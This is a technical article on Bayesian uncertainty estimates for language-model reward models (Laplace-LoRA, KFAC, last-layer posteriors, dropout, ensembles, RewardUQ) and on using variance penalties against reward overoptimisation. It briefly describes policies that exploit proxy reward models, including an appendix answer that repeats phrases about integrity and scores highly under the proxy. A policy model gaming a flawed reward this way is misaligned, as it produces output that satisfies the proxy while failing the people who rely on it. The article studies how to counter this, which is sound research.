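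Reward models have many weights like v. Each comparison adds a single term p(1 − p)ggᵀ to the curvature, which constrains only one direction in weight space. In Yang and colleagues' setup, rank-8 adapters on Llama 2, a language model with 7 billion weights, have about 6 million weights. Even 46,000 comparisons could constrain fewer than 1% of the directions in that space, and the posterior would equal the prior along the rest.

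This also makes the method attractive for best-of-n. Answers like those in the training data have small variance because their gradients lie in directions that the comparisons constrain. The gradients of unusual answers also have components in directions that the comparisons don't constrain, so the approximation gives these answers more uncertainty, as a Gaussian process does far from its measurements. How much more depends on α and on the assumption that every adapter weight has the same prior, centred on the pretrained model.

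Yang and colleagues choose α by maximising the marginal likelihood, the probability of the training data averaged over the prior. The Laplace approximation estimates this by multiplying the peak of the unnormalised posterior by its width. In the example with ten comparisons, the marginal likelihood is four times as high for α = 1 as for α = 0.01, and all of this difference comes from w. For v, a wider prior has a proportionally lower peak, so v multiplies the marginal likelihood by 1 whatever α is. The weights that the data constrain therefore determine α, and the method applies the same value to weights about which there is no evidence.

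### Making the curvature affordable

For 6 million weights, H has 36 trillion entries. Yang and colleagues treat each adapter matrix as a separate layer, ignore interactions between layers, and use a Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) within each layer.

In one layer, the gradient for the weight between input i and output j is the input's value aᵢ times the gradient gⱼ at the output. Computing the exact curvature requires the average of aᵢaₖgⱼgₗ for every combination of two inputs and two outputs. KFAC approximates this average by the average of aᵢaₖ times the average of gⱼgₗ, so it stores only two small matrices, one for the inputs and one for the outputs. Adding α and inverting also take little compute, because the eigenvalues of the whole block are the products of the eigenvalues of the two small matrices.

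An adapter matrix with 8 rows and 4,096 columns has 32,768 weights, so its curvature block has about a billion entries. KFAC approximates the block with two Kronecker factors, which together have 4,096² + 8², or about 17 million, entries. This is still about as many as the frozen weight matrix has, so Yang and colleagues also compress the larger factor to low rank.

KFAC can underestimate the uncertainty that v represents. Suppose a layer has two inputs, two outputs and two training examples. The first example involves only input 1 and output 1, and the second only input 2 and output 2, with all values equal to 1. The exact curvature is 1 for the two weights that connect input 1 to output 1 and input 2 to output 2, and 0 for the other two. KFAC gives all four a curvature of ½. With α = 0.01, the exact standard deviations are 1.0 for the first two weights and 10 for the others, while KFAC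 gives 1.4 for all four. Real layers are less extreme, but the example shows how an answer that combines familiar parts in an unfamiliar way might receive too little variance.

A simpler approximation that ignores all correlations between weights did not consistently improve calibration in Yang and colleagues' tests, so they consider KFAC worth the extra computation. *Bayesian Entropy-based Reordering for Calibrated Diffusion Language Models* (2026) builds on this approach by applying the same kind of curvature to a fixed model without training any adapters.

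### Calibration on multiple-choice questions

Yang and colleagues first tested their method, Laplace-LoRA, on common-sense questions. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on six small datasets and averaged the predicted probabilities over the posterior, which moves uncertain predictions towards an even split. In the two-weight example, a reward difference of 1.39 gives a probability of 80%, but averaging lowers it to about 60% if the difference has a standard deviation of 5.0.

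The table gives the ECE for five of the datasets. The first three columns of results come from models after 5,000 training steps, with α chosen by marginal likelihood. For the last two columns, Yang and colleagues held back a fifth of the training data to tune each method. Temperature scaling divides all of a model's logits, the scores it converts into probabilities, by one number. This makes every prediction less extreme and doesn't use a posterior.

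| Dataset | Ordinary fine-tuning | Ensemble of three | Laplace | Temperature scaling, tuned | Laplace, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winogrande, small | 0.312 | 0.247 | 0.021 | 0.128 | 0.078 |
| Winogrande, medium | 0.230 | 0.179 | 0.074 | 0.063 | 0.048 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.134 | 0.099 | 0.054 | 0.047 | 0.034 |
| OpenBookQA | 0.161 | 0.133 | 0.064 | 0.072 | 0.035 |
| BoolQ | 0.040 | 0.035 | 0.021 | 0.025 | 0.019 |

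Laplace-LoRA was far better calibrated than ordinary fine-tuning and clearly better than the ensemble, at almost the same accuracy. Its advantage over temperature scaling was smaller, and on the sixth dataset, ARC-Challenge, temperature scaling did better (0.046 against 0.075, where lower is better). Most of the improvement therefore came from making an overconfident model less confident, which temperature scaling does with a single number. But that number cannot assign different uncertainties to two answers with the same score, which a best-of-n penalty requires.

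In a harder test with questions from other subjects, a model fine-tuned on OpenBookQA had an ECE of 0.342 on health and 0.352 on law. Laplace-LoRA reduced these to 0.179 and 0.247. These are large improvements, but probabilities that are off by 18 to 25 percentage points on average are still badly calibrated. A search through thousands of answers tends to select unfamiliar cases of this kind.

### A reward model with a variance for every answer

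A year later, the same group applied the method to reward models in *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024), following the experimental setup of Coste and colleagues. A language model with 1.4 billion parameters wrote the answers, and the same kind of 7-billion-parameter "gold" reward model labelled them. The group then trained a reward model on these labels, using rank-8 adapters on a 70-million-parameter Pythia model, and computed the Laplace variance Λ for its scores.

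They then generated 12,500 answers for each of 1,000 new prompts. To estimate best-of-n results for smaller n without generating new answers, they used a formula that averages over every possible subset of n answers. At n = 12,500 there is only one subset, so the estimate depends on a single chosen answer per prompt.

They tried two penalised scores,

r − k√Λ and r − kΛ,

with k between 1 and 10. Without a penalty, the gold reward of the chosen answers began to fall when n was very large, although the small model's score kept rising. Both penalties improved the gold reward considerably in this range. The two performed similarly, with perhaps a slight advantage for the variance at smaller n. When Yang and colleagues raised k further, the standard-deviation penalty deteriorated more than the variance penalty. They also report gains over ensembles, and further gains from combining an ensemble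 with the Laplace approximation.

One reason to penalize the variance rather than the standard deviation does not depend on these results. Comparisons never determine a constant added to every answer's reward, so if the model has a weight for that constant, that weight's variance stays at the prior's value. Suppose this adds 100 to the variance of each of two answers, which would otherwise have variances of 0.3 and 1.3. The variance penalties still differ by k, but the difference between the standard deviations shrinks from 0.59 to 0.05, so a penalty on the standard deviation almost stops distinguishing the answers.

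The experiment measured gold reward and did not check whether intervals from Λ contain the true reward as often as they should. Better selection is only weak evidence that they do, because if every variance were ten times too large, dividing k by ten would give exactly the same choices. A developer who tunes k therefore can't learn whether the intervals have the right width. The experiment does support the claim that Λ tends to be larger for answers that the small model overrates.

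Researchers could check coverage in this setup, but they would first have to change the labels, drawing them at random from the gold model's probabilities as Gleave and Irving did with their oracle. If the response the gold model scores higher always wins, the labels contain no information about the size of the reward difference. With random labels, researchers could count how often the intervals for the reward difference contain the gold model's value.

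The paper's conclusion also reports that Laplace-LoRA achieved the highest gold reward in reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. One appendix is supposed to give the reinforcement-learning settings but lists only those for supervised fine-tuning and for training the reward model. Without them, other researchers would find the result hard to reproduce, so it deserves less weight than the best-of-n results. Another appendix shows a language model's answer after extreme overoptimisation, which repeats phrases about ensuring integrity and quality until it breaks off. The small reward model scored this answer 7.1 and the gold model scored it −0.9. The example illustrates the problem but is not evidence that the Laplace penalty solves it.

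### Why subtract the variance?

A developer who wants the highest average reward should choose the answer with the highest posterior mean μ and ignore the variance σ². A penalty on the variance follows if she minds bad answers more than she values good ones. She can express this preference by giving a reward r the utility −exp(−βr), where a larger β means more aversion to risk.

If r is normal with mean μ and variance σ², finding the average utility means integrating exp(−βr) times the normal density. Completing the square in the exponent gives

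−βr − (r − μ)²/(2σ²) = −(r − μ + βσ²)²/(2σ²) − βμ + β²σ²/2.

The first term on the right is another normal curve with the same width, so it integrates to 1 once normalised. The average utility is therefore −exp(−βμ + β²σ²/2), which is the utility of a guaranteed reward of

μ − βσ²/2.

With β = 1, the penalty is half the variance, as in the earlier example with answers A and B. Hahami and colleagues reached the same rule by imagining an adversary, and their β is the reciprocal of the β used here.

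They also derive a rule that adds a term proportional to the variance instead of subtracting it. This rule comes from treating "this answer is optimal" as an event whose probability grows exponentially with the reward, then averaging over the uncertain reward. Both derivations use the same posterior, and the sign depends on whether the developer wants to avoid bad surprises or is happy to gamble on good ones.

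Hahami and colleagues stress that the penalised reward is only as informative as the posterior behind it. Developers who tune the weight on the variance may unknowingly be correcting for a variance of the wrong size, but a weight fixed by theory does not correct for this. Hahami and colleagues also note that the usual labels discard information about confidence, since a comparison can get the same label whether 51% or 99% of people prefer the first answer. They suggest training on graded labels with a loss such as the squared error of the probability.

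If the model and the prior were right and the posterior exact, best-of-n on the posterior mean would never overoptimise. In that case, the expected true reward of any answer, given the data, would be its posterior mean, even if the answer was chosen because its mean was the highest of 12,500. Yang and colleagues' unpenalised scores did lead to overoptimisation, so those scores were not the posterior means of a correct model.

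Their appendix lists a weight decay of zero, so nothing in the loss pulled the weights towards the centre of the prior, which may be part of the explanation. In the one-weight example, training without the prior gives a score of 1.39 after either 8 wins in 10 or 800 in 1,000. With α = 1, the exact posterior mean is 0.94 in the first case and about 1.38 in the second. Subtracting the Laplace variance from the unpenalised scores gives similar values, 1.00 and 1.38. The penalty can therefore approximate the shrinkage that a full Bayesian calculation would apply. It cannot correct an error that the data support, such as a preference for long answers, because the variance is small there.

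### How close is the approximation to the exact posterior?

For one weight, a Laplace approximation can be checked against a posterior computed on a grid. For a whole network, the nearest equivalent to the grid is a very long MCMC run. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) reports such runs using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a version of MCMC that uses the gradient of the posterior to propose distant moves. The networks classified small images and film reviews, and were tiny compared with a language model.

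Even so, the runs used 512 of Google's specialised processors. For CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten classes, each sample took 70,248 passes through the training data. The three chains of 290 samples, including the first 50 discarded from each, took about 61 million passes in total. The result was still not exact. The chains agreed well on most predictions but not on some of the weights, which suggests that they had explored different parts of the posterior.

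Ensembles and the other methods that need less computation gave predictive distributions noticeably different from those of these runs. Ensembles came closer than a standard variational approximation, which supports using them even though they have no explicit prior. Izmailov and colleagues did not run a Laplace approximation in their comparisons on images and text, but they expected any single normal distribution to miss much of the posterior. In a two-dimensional slice, samples from one chain fell into three regions that looked separate. Adapters add another difficulty, because doubling B and halving A leaves the product BA unchanged. The likelihood is therefore constant along a curve, and a normal distribution can follow that curve only near one point.

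But a closer approximation might not be more useful. On ordinary test images, the long runs had better accuracy than ensembles and a comparable ECE. On images corrupted with noise or blur, they did worse than ensembles, and when the corruption was severe they did worse than even a single ordinary network. The problem with v is one plausible reason. Corruption may make the output depend on weights that the training images never constrained, and these still vary as widely as under the prior. A reward model could have the same problem with unusual answers, and computing its posterior more exactly would not fix a bad prior.

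In *Bayesian Adaptation Gym*, the main recent benchmark for adapters, Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues (2026) judged the methods by their predictions and included no comparable run. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters to answer multiple-choice questions, some of them about images. They compared Laplace-LoRA with ensembles, temperature scaling and several newer methods, but none of their tasks involved a reward model.

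The first finding weakens the earlier evidence for Laplace-LoRA. On several of the datasets in the 2023 tests, fine-tuning now barely improves accuracy, which rose only from 91.2% to 91.8% on ARC-Challenge. Improving calibration on these datasets mostly means correcting the model's confidence in answers it could already give before fine-tuning, and temperature scaling did this about as well as two of the newer Bayesian methods. On Winogrande, where fine-tuning raised accuracy from 51% to 76%, the Bayesian methods helped when the training set was small. With more data, all the methods gave similar results.

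Samplawski and colleagues found that Laplace-LoRA performed inconsistently across datasets. When they added heavy noise to medical images, it was less confident in its wrong answers than ordinary fine-tuning was. But it did worse than the other Bayesian methods in active learning, where the model started with ten labelled examples and chose ten more in each round. The researchers suspect that so few examples give a poor estimate of the curvature.

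It also used far more memory than the other methods when making predictions. Yang and colleagues reported an overhead of only 1–5% in 2023, but measured it during fine-tuning. *Scalable Bayesian Low-Rank Adaptation of Large Language Models* (2025) points out that the method must also backpropagate through the network at test time, because Λ depends on the gradient J of each new answer. For 1,000 prompts with 12,500 answers each, that means computing 12.5 million gradients, which is manageable for a model with 70 million parameters but takes a lot of compute for one with 7 billion.

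The methods that did best in the benchmark are not obviously closer to the exact posterior. One of them, TFB, adds noise to trained adapters and increases it until performance on a reference dataset drops by more than a set tolerance, so the tolerance determines the width of its distribution. Another, ScalaBL, which comes from the same group as the benchmark, learns a distribution over only eight numbers for each adapted weight matrix and treats A and B as known. It was especially strong in active learning, and Samplawski and colleagues suggest that having so few uncertain numbers helps prevent overfitting. Good predictions make a method useful but don't establish how much of the posterior it has captured. A long MCMC run would check this directly for ScalaBL, and should be far more feasible than a run over millions of weights because ScalaBL has only several hundred uncertain numbers in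 a whole model.

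## A Bayesian last layer on fixed features

Most of the difficulty with adapters came from having millions of uncertain weights inside a nonlinear network. A Bayesian last layer avoids this by treating only the final layer of the reward model as uncertain. The developer runs each prompt and answer through the network, takes the vector z of numbers that reaches the final layer, and treats those numbers as fixed features of the answer. The reward is then

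r = θᵀz,

which multiplies each feature by its weight in θ and adds up the results. A 70-million-parameter Pythia model has 512 features and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model has 4,096.

*RewardUQ* gives the formulas for the posterior. The prior on θ is normal with mean zero and precision α for every weight. In the Laplace approximation, the gradient of a reward difference is now just the difference between two feature vectors, so the curvature is

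H = Σ p(1 − p)(z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ + αI,

where z⁺ belongs to the preferred answer and z⁻ to the rejected one. The posterior for θ is normal with covariance H⁻¹, and the reward of an answer with features z has standard deviation

√(zᵀH⁻¹z).

A Bayesian last layer avoids several approximations that adapters needed. The reward is exactly linear in θ, so the term that could make variances negative is zero and the network doesn't have to be linearised. The posterior has a single peak. For 512 features, H has 262,144 entries, compared with 36 trillion for the adapters, so a developer can store and invert all of it. The remaining approximation is treating the posterior as normal, which worked well for 8 wins in 10 and badly for 10 wins in 10 with a weak prior. Because there is one peak and only a few hundred weights, a developer can check this approximation against a long MCMC run, which is infeasible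 for a whole language model.

### Two features

Suppose there are only two features. Feature 1 measures the length of an answer and feature 2 the amount of computer code in it. People make 100 comparisons, and in each one the two answers differ by 1 in length and contain equal amounts of code. They prefer the longer answer about 72% of the time, so p(1 − p) is 0.2. With α = 1,

H = diag(100 × 0.2 + 1, 1) = diag(21, 1).

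The table gives the standard deviation of the reward for several answers, and what it would be after 10,000 comparisons of the same kind.

| Features of the answer | 100 comparisons | 10,000 comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | 1.02 | 1.00 |
| (10, 0) | 2.18 | 0.22 |

The comparisons reduce the uncertainty about length but leave the uncertainty about code at its prior value. The number of compared answers that contained code does not affect this, because H depends only on how the two answers in a pair differ.

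Suppose someone inserts a false claim into an answer and the network still produces the same z. Every value of θ then gives the true and false versions the same reward, so the uncertainty in the reward is the same for both, and the difference between their rewards has a standard deviation of zero.

In active learning, p changes whenever θ does, so the developer has to recompute the whole sum in H after each update. *RewardUQ* follows earlier work in dropping the factor p(1 − p), so that each new comparison only adds a term. In the example, this gives H = diag(101, 1) and lowers the uncertainty about length from 0.22 to 0.10. If the factor is the same for every comparison, a developer can correct for dropping it by adjusting α and rescaling the result. Here, α = 5 gives diag(105, 5), which is five times the original H. This correction does not work when the factors differ, because dropping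 them gives every comparison the same weight. A comparison that the model predicts with 95% confidence should count about a fifth as much as one it predicts with 50% confidence.

### A Gaussian process with a linear kernel

Because θ is normal under the prior, so are the rewards of any set of answers, jointly, and the covariance between the rewards of two answers is zᵀz′/α. The reward function therefore has a Gaussian process prior, like the one Kennedy and O'Hagan put on the discrepancy, but with a linear kernel instead of the squared exponential.

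The posterior also has the form it takes in physical calibration. To this approximation, a comparison is a measurement of the reward difference with noise variance 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 5 in the example. Averaging 100 such measurements gives a noise variance of 0.05. The prior variance of the weight on length is 1, so the Gaussian-process formula gives a posterior variance of

1 − 1²/(1 + 0.05) = 0.048,

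or 1/21, the same as from H. The two routes always agree, but they differ in cost. The Gaussian-process formula solves with a matrix that has a row for each comparison, which for 46,000 comparisons takes on the order of 10¹⁴ operations. Building H for 512 features takes about 10¹⁰.

Of the methods for reward models, this one is the most similar to physical calibration. With a single feature x, it amounts to fitting the straight-line simulator θx to data from the machine with friction, without a discrepancy term. However, an engineer measures x with an instrument and has a physical reason for using a straight line. A reward model gets its features from a trained network, and the individual weights have no meaning outside that network.

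Like that straight line, the linear kernel can make the model overconfident far from the data, because the uncertainty there does not return to its prior value as it would under a squared exponential kernel. In the example, 10,000 comparisons between answers of ordinary length reduce the uncertainty about an answer of length 10 to 0.22, even though nobody has judged an answer close to that length. If people stop preferring longer answers at some point, the posterior's predictions beyond it will be wrong but have little uncertainty. Best-of-n sampling can find answers that long, and a penalty based on √(zᵀH⁻¹z) would hardly lower their scores.

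### Why comparisons need the joint calculation

Take an answer with features z = (1, 1) and another with z′ = (0, 1). Their rewards have standard deviations of 1.02 and 1, so intervals of one standard deviation around each have half-widths that sum to about 2.02. But nearly all of this uncertainty is about the value of code, and both answers contain the same amount of it. If code is worth more than the model estimates, both rewards rise together. The variance of the difference includes this covariance:

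Var(r − r′) = 1.048 + 1 − 2 × 1 = 0.048.

The standard deviation is 0.22. Substituting the feature difference, (1, 0), for z in the formula is the quicker way to get it.

If the first answer's reward is higher by 1, the joint calculation gives a probability between 69% and 77% that people prefer it. Pairing the top of one reward interval with the bottom of the other gives a range from 26% to 95%, which is too wide to show which answer is better, even though 100 comparisons have tested exactly this difference.

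The separate intervals can also rank pairs wrongly. For z′ = (0, 1) and an answer with features (0, 0), the half-widths sum to 1, and the reward difference also has a standard deviation of 1. The separate intervals make this pair look half as uncertain as the first one, but it is more than four times as uncertain. An active learner that used the separate intervals would ask people about length again before asking about code.

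*RewardUQ* computes its bounds on preference probabilities from a separate interval for each score. The standard deviation of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two standard deviations, so using separate intervals can only make the bounds wider. The paper's calibration measure for bounds penalises only bounds that are too narrow, so it cannot detect the extra width. For ensembles, the relevant spread is also that of the difference between two scores. The members may disagree little about this difference even if they disagree a lot about each score.

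### Choosing comparisons with a last-layer posterior

Cercola and colleagues used the last-layer posterior to decide which pairs of answers to label. Their program draws a value of θ from the posterior and picks the answer that scores highest under it. It then picks a rival based on its predicted score and the variance in its probability of beating the first answer, favoring high values of both. Computing that variance requires the joint calculation, because the same draw of θ has to score both answers.

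Cercola and colleagues report relative gains in accuracy over random pairs of 6% with 1,400 labels and 14% with 3,500, or 3.6 and 8.6 percentage points. With 1,400 labels, choosing the rival purely by variance gave 59.6% accuracy and purely by score 59.3%, so the experiment doesn't show which criterion helped. Both figures also came from only 500 test comparisons, which alone gives a standard error of about two percentage points.

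They also compared their method with a conventional Gaussian process at finding the lowest point of the Rosenbrock function, a standard test function with a long curved valley, using only comparisons between pairs of points. Their reward model was a small neural network with a Laplace approximation over its last layer, and the Gaussian process used a Matérn kernel directly on the coordinates.

| Dimensions | Last-layer method | Gaussian process |
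|---|---|---|
| 2 | 44% lower final error on average | About 850 comparisons in the ten-hour limit |
| 5 | Matched the other method's final error 200 comparisons sooner | Slower to converge |
| 10 | Completed all 4,000 comparisons | Ran out of memory after 650 |
| 50 | Still improving after ten hours | Infeasible |

Cercola and colleagues attribute the difference to the computation Gaussian processes require, which grows as the cube of the number of comparisons. That may explain the running time but not the memory use. Comparing 650 pairs involves at most 1,300 points, whose covariance matrix takes up about 14 megabytes, and the machine had 13 gigabytes. The failure in ten dimensions therefore probably came from something else in the implementation. The network also learned its own features from the comparisons while the Gaussian process used a standard kernel, so the features may explain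 the results as much as the posterior does. The experiments measured how quickly each method found a good point but didn't test whether its intervals contained the truth.

### A penalty from the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, used a similar quantity to limit overoptimisation in reinforcement learning. They first train an ordinary reward model, including its earlier layers, and add the uncertainty estimate afterwards. For an answer with features z, the uncertainty is

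b√(zᵀM⁻¹z),

where b sets the width of the interval. M plays the role of H, but Zhang and colleagues build it by summing zzᵀ over every answer in the data, whereas H sums over differences between answers.

This changes what the uncertainty measures. Suppose all 200 answers in the 100 comparisons above contained one unit of code, so that each comparison was between an answer with features (1, 1) and one with features (0, 1). H is still diag(21, 1), with uncertainties of 0.22 for length and 1 for code. With the same prior precision, M gives 0.14 for length and 0.10 for code (before multiplying by b). The value of code looks better known than the value of length, although the comparisons provide no information about it. M measures whether similar answers appeared in the training data. This may well be useful for detecting unusual answers, but it isn't the posterior uncertainty about the reward.

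It also weakens the theory. Zhang and colleagues prove that, for an infinitely wide network, the error of a reward is with high probability at most b√(zᵀM⁻¹z) plus a constant. Their proof adapts a bound for problems in which each option gets its own outcome. The comparisons in the example put no limit on the weight for code, so we can't use them to find a finite b that makes the bound true. In practice, Zhang and colleagues choose b² from 1, 5, 10 and 15 based on how training goes.

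They then use the uncertainty in two ways. The simpler one subtracts it from each answer's reward. The other, called AdvPO, looks for the worst plausible θ for the language model's answers as a whole. Let g be the average feature vector of those answers minus the average for a set of reference answers, such as ones that people preferred. Among all θ in an ellipsoid around the trained weights θ̂, the worst gives an average advantage over the reference answers of

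θ̂ᵀg − b√(gᵀM⁻¹g).

This is the joint calculation again, since any uncertainty that the model's answers share with the reference answers cancels. It is also less pessimistic than penalising each answer separately. Suppose half of the model's answers have one more unit of code than the reference answers and half have one less. With diag(21, 1) in place of M and b = 1, each answer's reward relative to the reference has an uncertainty of 1, so penalising the answers separately gives an average penalty of 1. But g and AdvPO's penalty are both zero, because a θ that overrates half of the answers underrates the other half by the same amount. A zero penalty is right for a developer who cares about the average reward, but one who particularly wants to avoid bad individual answers would have reason to keep the larger penalty.

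To test the uncertainty itself, Zhang and colleagues used a 13-billion-parameter reward model as the true reward and a 7-billion-parameter one as the proxy. They sampled labels from the larger model's probabilities and corrupted 30% of them. During reinforcement learning without a KL penalty, the last-layer uncertainty rose as the proxy's scores diverged from the true reward. An ensemble of three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this gap less well, especially on summaries, and using five members did not fix this. The comparison somewhat favours the last layer, because its features come from a larger model. A quantity that grows as the language model drifts from its starting point, such as the KL divergence, might also track the gap. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the uncertainty is a useful warning signal than that its intervals are the correct size.

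They also trained on human preferences and compared the resulting language models on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of answers twice, with the order swapped, and three people decided the cases where it was inconsistent or declared a tie. The percentages in the table are the first method's wins and losses, and most of the rest are ties.

| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
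|---|---|---|
| Penalty on each answer, against no penalty | 33.5% – 27.0% | 50% – 30% |
| Penalty on each answer, against the same with the 3-billion ensemble | 39.5% – 31.0% | 64% – 26% |
| AdvPO, against no penalty | 31.0% – 20.0% | 75% – 18% |
| AdvPO, against no penalty but with reference answers | 35.5% – 25.0% | 55% – 39% |
| AdvPO, against AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% – 30.5% | 74% – 17% |
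| AdvPO, against an ensemble of five LoRA adapters | 65.5% – 19.0% | 84% – 16% |

Much of the largest gains on summaries seems to come from the reference answers. AdvPO beat ordinary training by 57 percentage points, but by only 16 when ordinary training also had reference answers. Only the second comparison isolates the uncertainty penalty. With 100 posts, that 16-point lead (55 to 39) could be chance, and so could the first dialogue result, 67 wins to 54. Still, every row favours the last-layer methods on both tasks, so they probably help somewhat.

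### One forward pass, closed form

The strongest argument for the method is that it adds little computation. The network already computes z to score an answer, and Hahami and colleagues point out that the variance then needs only a matrix-vector product, which takes about d² multiplications for d features. For 4,096 features that is about 17 million multiplications, a fraction of a percent of what a 7-billion-parameter model needs to process one token. By comparison, an ensemble of five separate reward models needs five forward passes, and a Laplace approximation over adapters needs a gradient for every answer.

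The closed form also avoids the sampling error of a variance estimated from a few ensemble members, because zᵀH⁻¹z can be calculated exactly given H. Since the approximate posterior for the reward is normal, Hahami and colleagues' pessimistic reward, the mean minus a multiple of the variance, follows from it without further approximation.

### Features treated as known

The posterior does not account for possible errors in z. Adding one uncertain weight, a, to the earlier layers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the network computes a single feature z = s₁ + a·s₂, where s₁ is the length of an answer and s₂ indicates whether it contains a false claim. Training gives θ = 1 and a = 0, so the network ignores false claims. The data are again 100 comparisons between answers that differ by 1 in length, but not in whether they contain a false claim.

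For an answer with s₁ = 1 and s₂ = 1, the last-layer posterior gives a standard deviation of 1/√21 = 0.22, the same as for an answer without the false claim. Suppose a is uncertain too, with a prior precision of 1. The comparisons contain no information about a, and the reward changes by θs₂ = 1 for each unit of a, so the variance becomes 1/21 + 1 and the standard deviation 1.02. The last-layer standard deviation is about a fifth of this because it is calculated as if the network's feature, which ignores false claims, were known to be correct.

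A Laplace approximation over adapters can include weights below the last layer, at least near their trained values. The infinite-width theory of He and colleagues also suggests that these weights matter to the uncertainty, since their kernel for the final layer alone gave a much smaller variance than the kernel that includes every layer. Zhang and colleagues' theorem includes the error from the features in an added constant, which they drop when comparing answers because it is the same for all of them. But the constant is only an upper limit on that error, and the actual error can be near zero for a familiar answer and close to the limit for an unfamiliar one.

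Fine-tuning makes it harder to defend the assumption that the features are fixed. Zhang and colleagues train all the layers on the same comparisons that they then use to compute M. In one place, Cercola and colleagues describe the language model as frozen, but in their experiment they trained its last two layers, about 6 million weights, and computed the posterior for roughly 512. Features learned partly from the data are uncertain for the same reason θ is. Freezing the pretrained network avoids using the data twice, but the method then depends heavily on the quality of the pretrained features, as *RewardUQ* found.

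Some evidence that the earlier layers matter comes from tests on robot policies rather than reward models. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) compared a two-member ensemble with a last-layer Laplace approximation on SmolVLA, a 550-million-parameter model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. They measured uncertainty as the disagreement between two versions of the model. For the ensemble, the second version was fine-tuned separately, and for the Laplace approximation it was drawn from the posterior over the final layer. They checked whether the robot succeeded less often on tasks with higher uncertainty.

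Over the first five rounds of training, the ensemble's uncertainty tracked success much better than the Laplace approximation's did. Fine-tuning a second ensemble member took 30 minutes, while fitting the Laplace approximation took about five hours on the same type of graphics card. Fitting shouldn't take as long for reward models, which output one number per answer instead of a long sequence of movements. The approximation also ignored correlations between weights, so a full H might have done better. The comparison measured correlation with success rates and did not test coverage.

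Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to the features. They replaced the second ensemble member with a copy of the model with random noise added to its weights, and used the disagreement to predict when a real robot would fail. With noise only in the part that generates movements, the balanced accuracy (the average of the detection rates for failures and successes) was at most 0.62, where guessing gives 0.5. Also adding noise to the part that processes images and language raised it to 0.68, close to the 0.70 of a separately trained member under the same settings.

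## Four methods measured side by side

The experiments on each method so far used different base models, data and tests, so their results are hard to compare. *RewardUQ* trains four kinds of reward model on the same comparisons and scores them all the same way.

| Method | Source of the spread | Largest base model |
|---|---|---|
| Head ensemble | 20 small networks, each with two layers of 128 units, on a frozen language model | 32 billion parameters |
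| Adapter ensemble | 8 LoRA adapters of rank 16, each with its own linear output layer | 4 billion |
| Dropout | 20 random masks on one preference-tuned language model | 4 billion |
| Bayesian linear head | Posterior over the final layer on a frozen language model | 32 billion |

The researchers ran the adapter ensemble and dropout only on models of up to 4 billion parameters because these methods need more computation. The base models were generic Qwen 3 language models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and Skywork-Reward-V2 models with 0.6 to 8 billion. The Skywork models are Qwen 3 models that had already been fine-tuned as reward models on about 26 million comparisons. The researchers trained on UltraFeedback (about 62,000 comparisons), a Skywork dataset (77,000) and the data for the Tulu 3 model (273,000). They tested on RewardBench, averaging over its four categories of chat, hard chat,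 safety and reasoning.

### Random masks in place of a posterior

Dropout, first used to reduce overfitting, sets a random fraction of a network's internal values to zero at each training step. In Monte Carlo dropout, the developer leaves dropout on after training, runs the same answer through the network several times and treats the spread of the outputs as epistemic uncertainty. According to *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* (2026), Gal and Ghahramani showed in 2016 that this is a form of variational approximation, which replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution.

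The two-feature reward model from the last section shows how simple that distribution can be. Suppose training gives length a weight of 0.94, which fits people's 72% preference for longer answers, and leaves the weight of code at 0. Dropout removes each feature with probability p and divides the remaining ones by 1 − p to keep the average unchanged. The variance of the reward is then

p/(1 − p) · Σ θᵢ²zᵢ².

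The table compares the resulting standard deviations, for p = 0.1, with those of the last-layer posterior.

| Features of the answer | Posterior, 100 comparisons | Posterior, 10,000 comparisons | Dropout, either dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

More data doesn't reduce the dropout spread, because the spread depends only on the trained weights and the dropout rate p. A developer can lower p as the data grows or let the network learn it. Dropout also gives code no uncertainty, although no comparison tested it, because its weight is zero. A large network would rarely leave a weight at exactly zero. Even so, the dropout masks don't measure how tightly the comparisons constrain each weight.

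Studies of neural-network surrogates for physics simulators show how much p matters. *Conformal Prediction for Neural Operators* (2026) reports the coverage of nominal 90% intervals.

| Dropout rate | Coverage | Ensemble size | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 18% | 2 | 52% |
| 0.05 | 25% | 3 | 62% |
| 0.10 | 31% | 5 | 68% |
| 0.20 | 43% | 7 | 72% |

*Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026) found the reverse on a simulated car bumper. Dropout with a learned rate reached full coverage with bands averaging 13.75 mm, while a ten-member ensemble had bands of 7.65 mm and less than half the intended coverage. Neither study justifies a general ranking of the two methods, but both measured coverage, which is harder to do for reward models.

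*RewardUQ* applies dropout to a language model trained by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no separate reward model. The implied reward of answer y to prompt x is

λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) + λ log Z(x),

where π is the probability that the trained model gives the answer, π₀ is the original model's probability and λ is a constant that the developer chooses. With λ = 0.1, an answer that has become four times as likely gains 0.14. The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels in comparisons. The masks act just before the layer that predicts the next word, so each mask gives slightly different probabilities and therefore a different reward.

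### Scoring confidence and accuracy together

Each of the four methods assigns each answer a reward r and an uncertainty u. The researchers use these to form the interval r ± βu, with a multiplier β that they choose. A prediction is "confident" if the intervals of the two answers being compared don't overlap, and "true" if the preferred answer has the higher reward. The confident-true rate is the share of all comparisons in which the prediction is both confident and true, and the confident-false rate is the share in which it is confident but false.

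The ranking score combines these rates. Let T and F be the numbers of right and wrong predictions, and CT and CF the numbers of each that are confident. The score is

CT / (T + 0.2F) − CF / (F + 0.2T).

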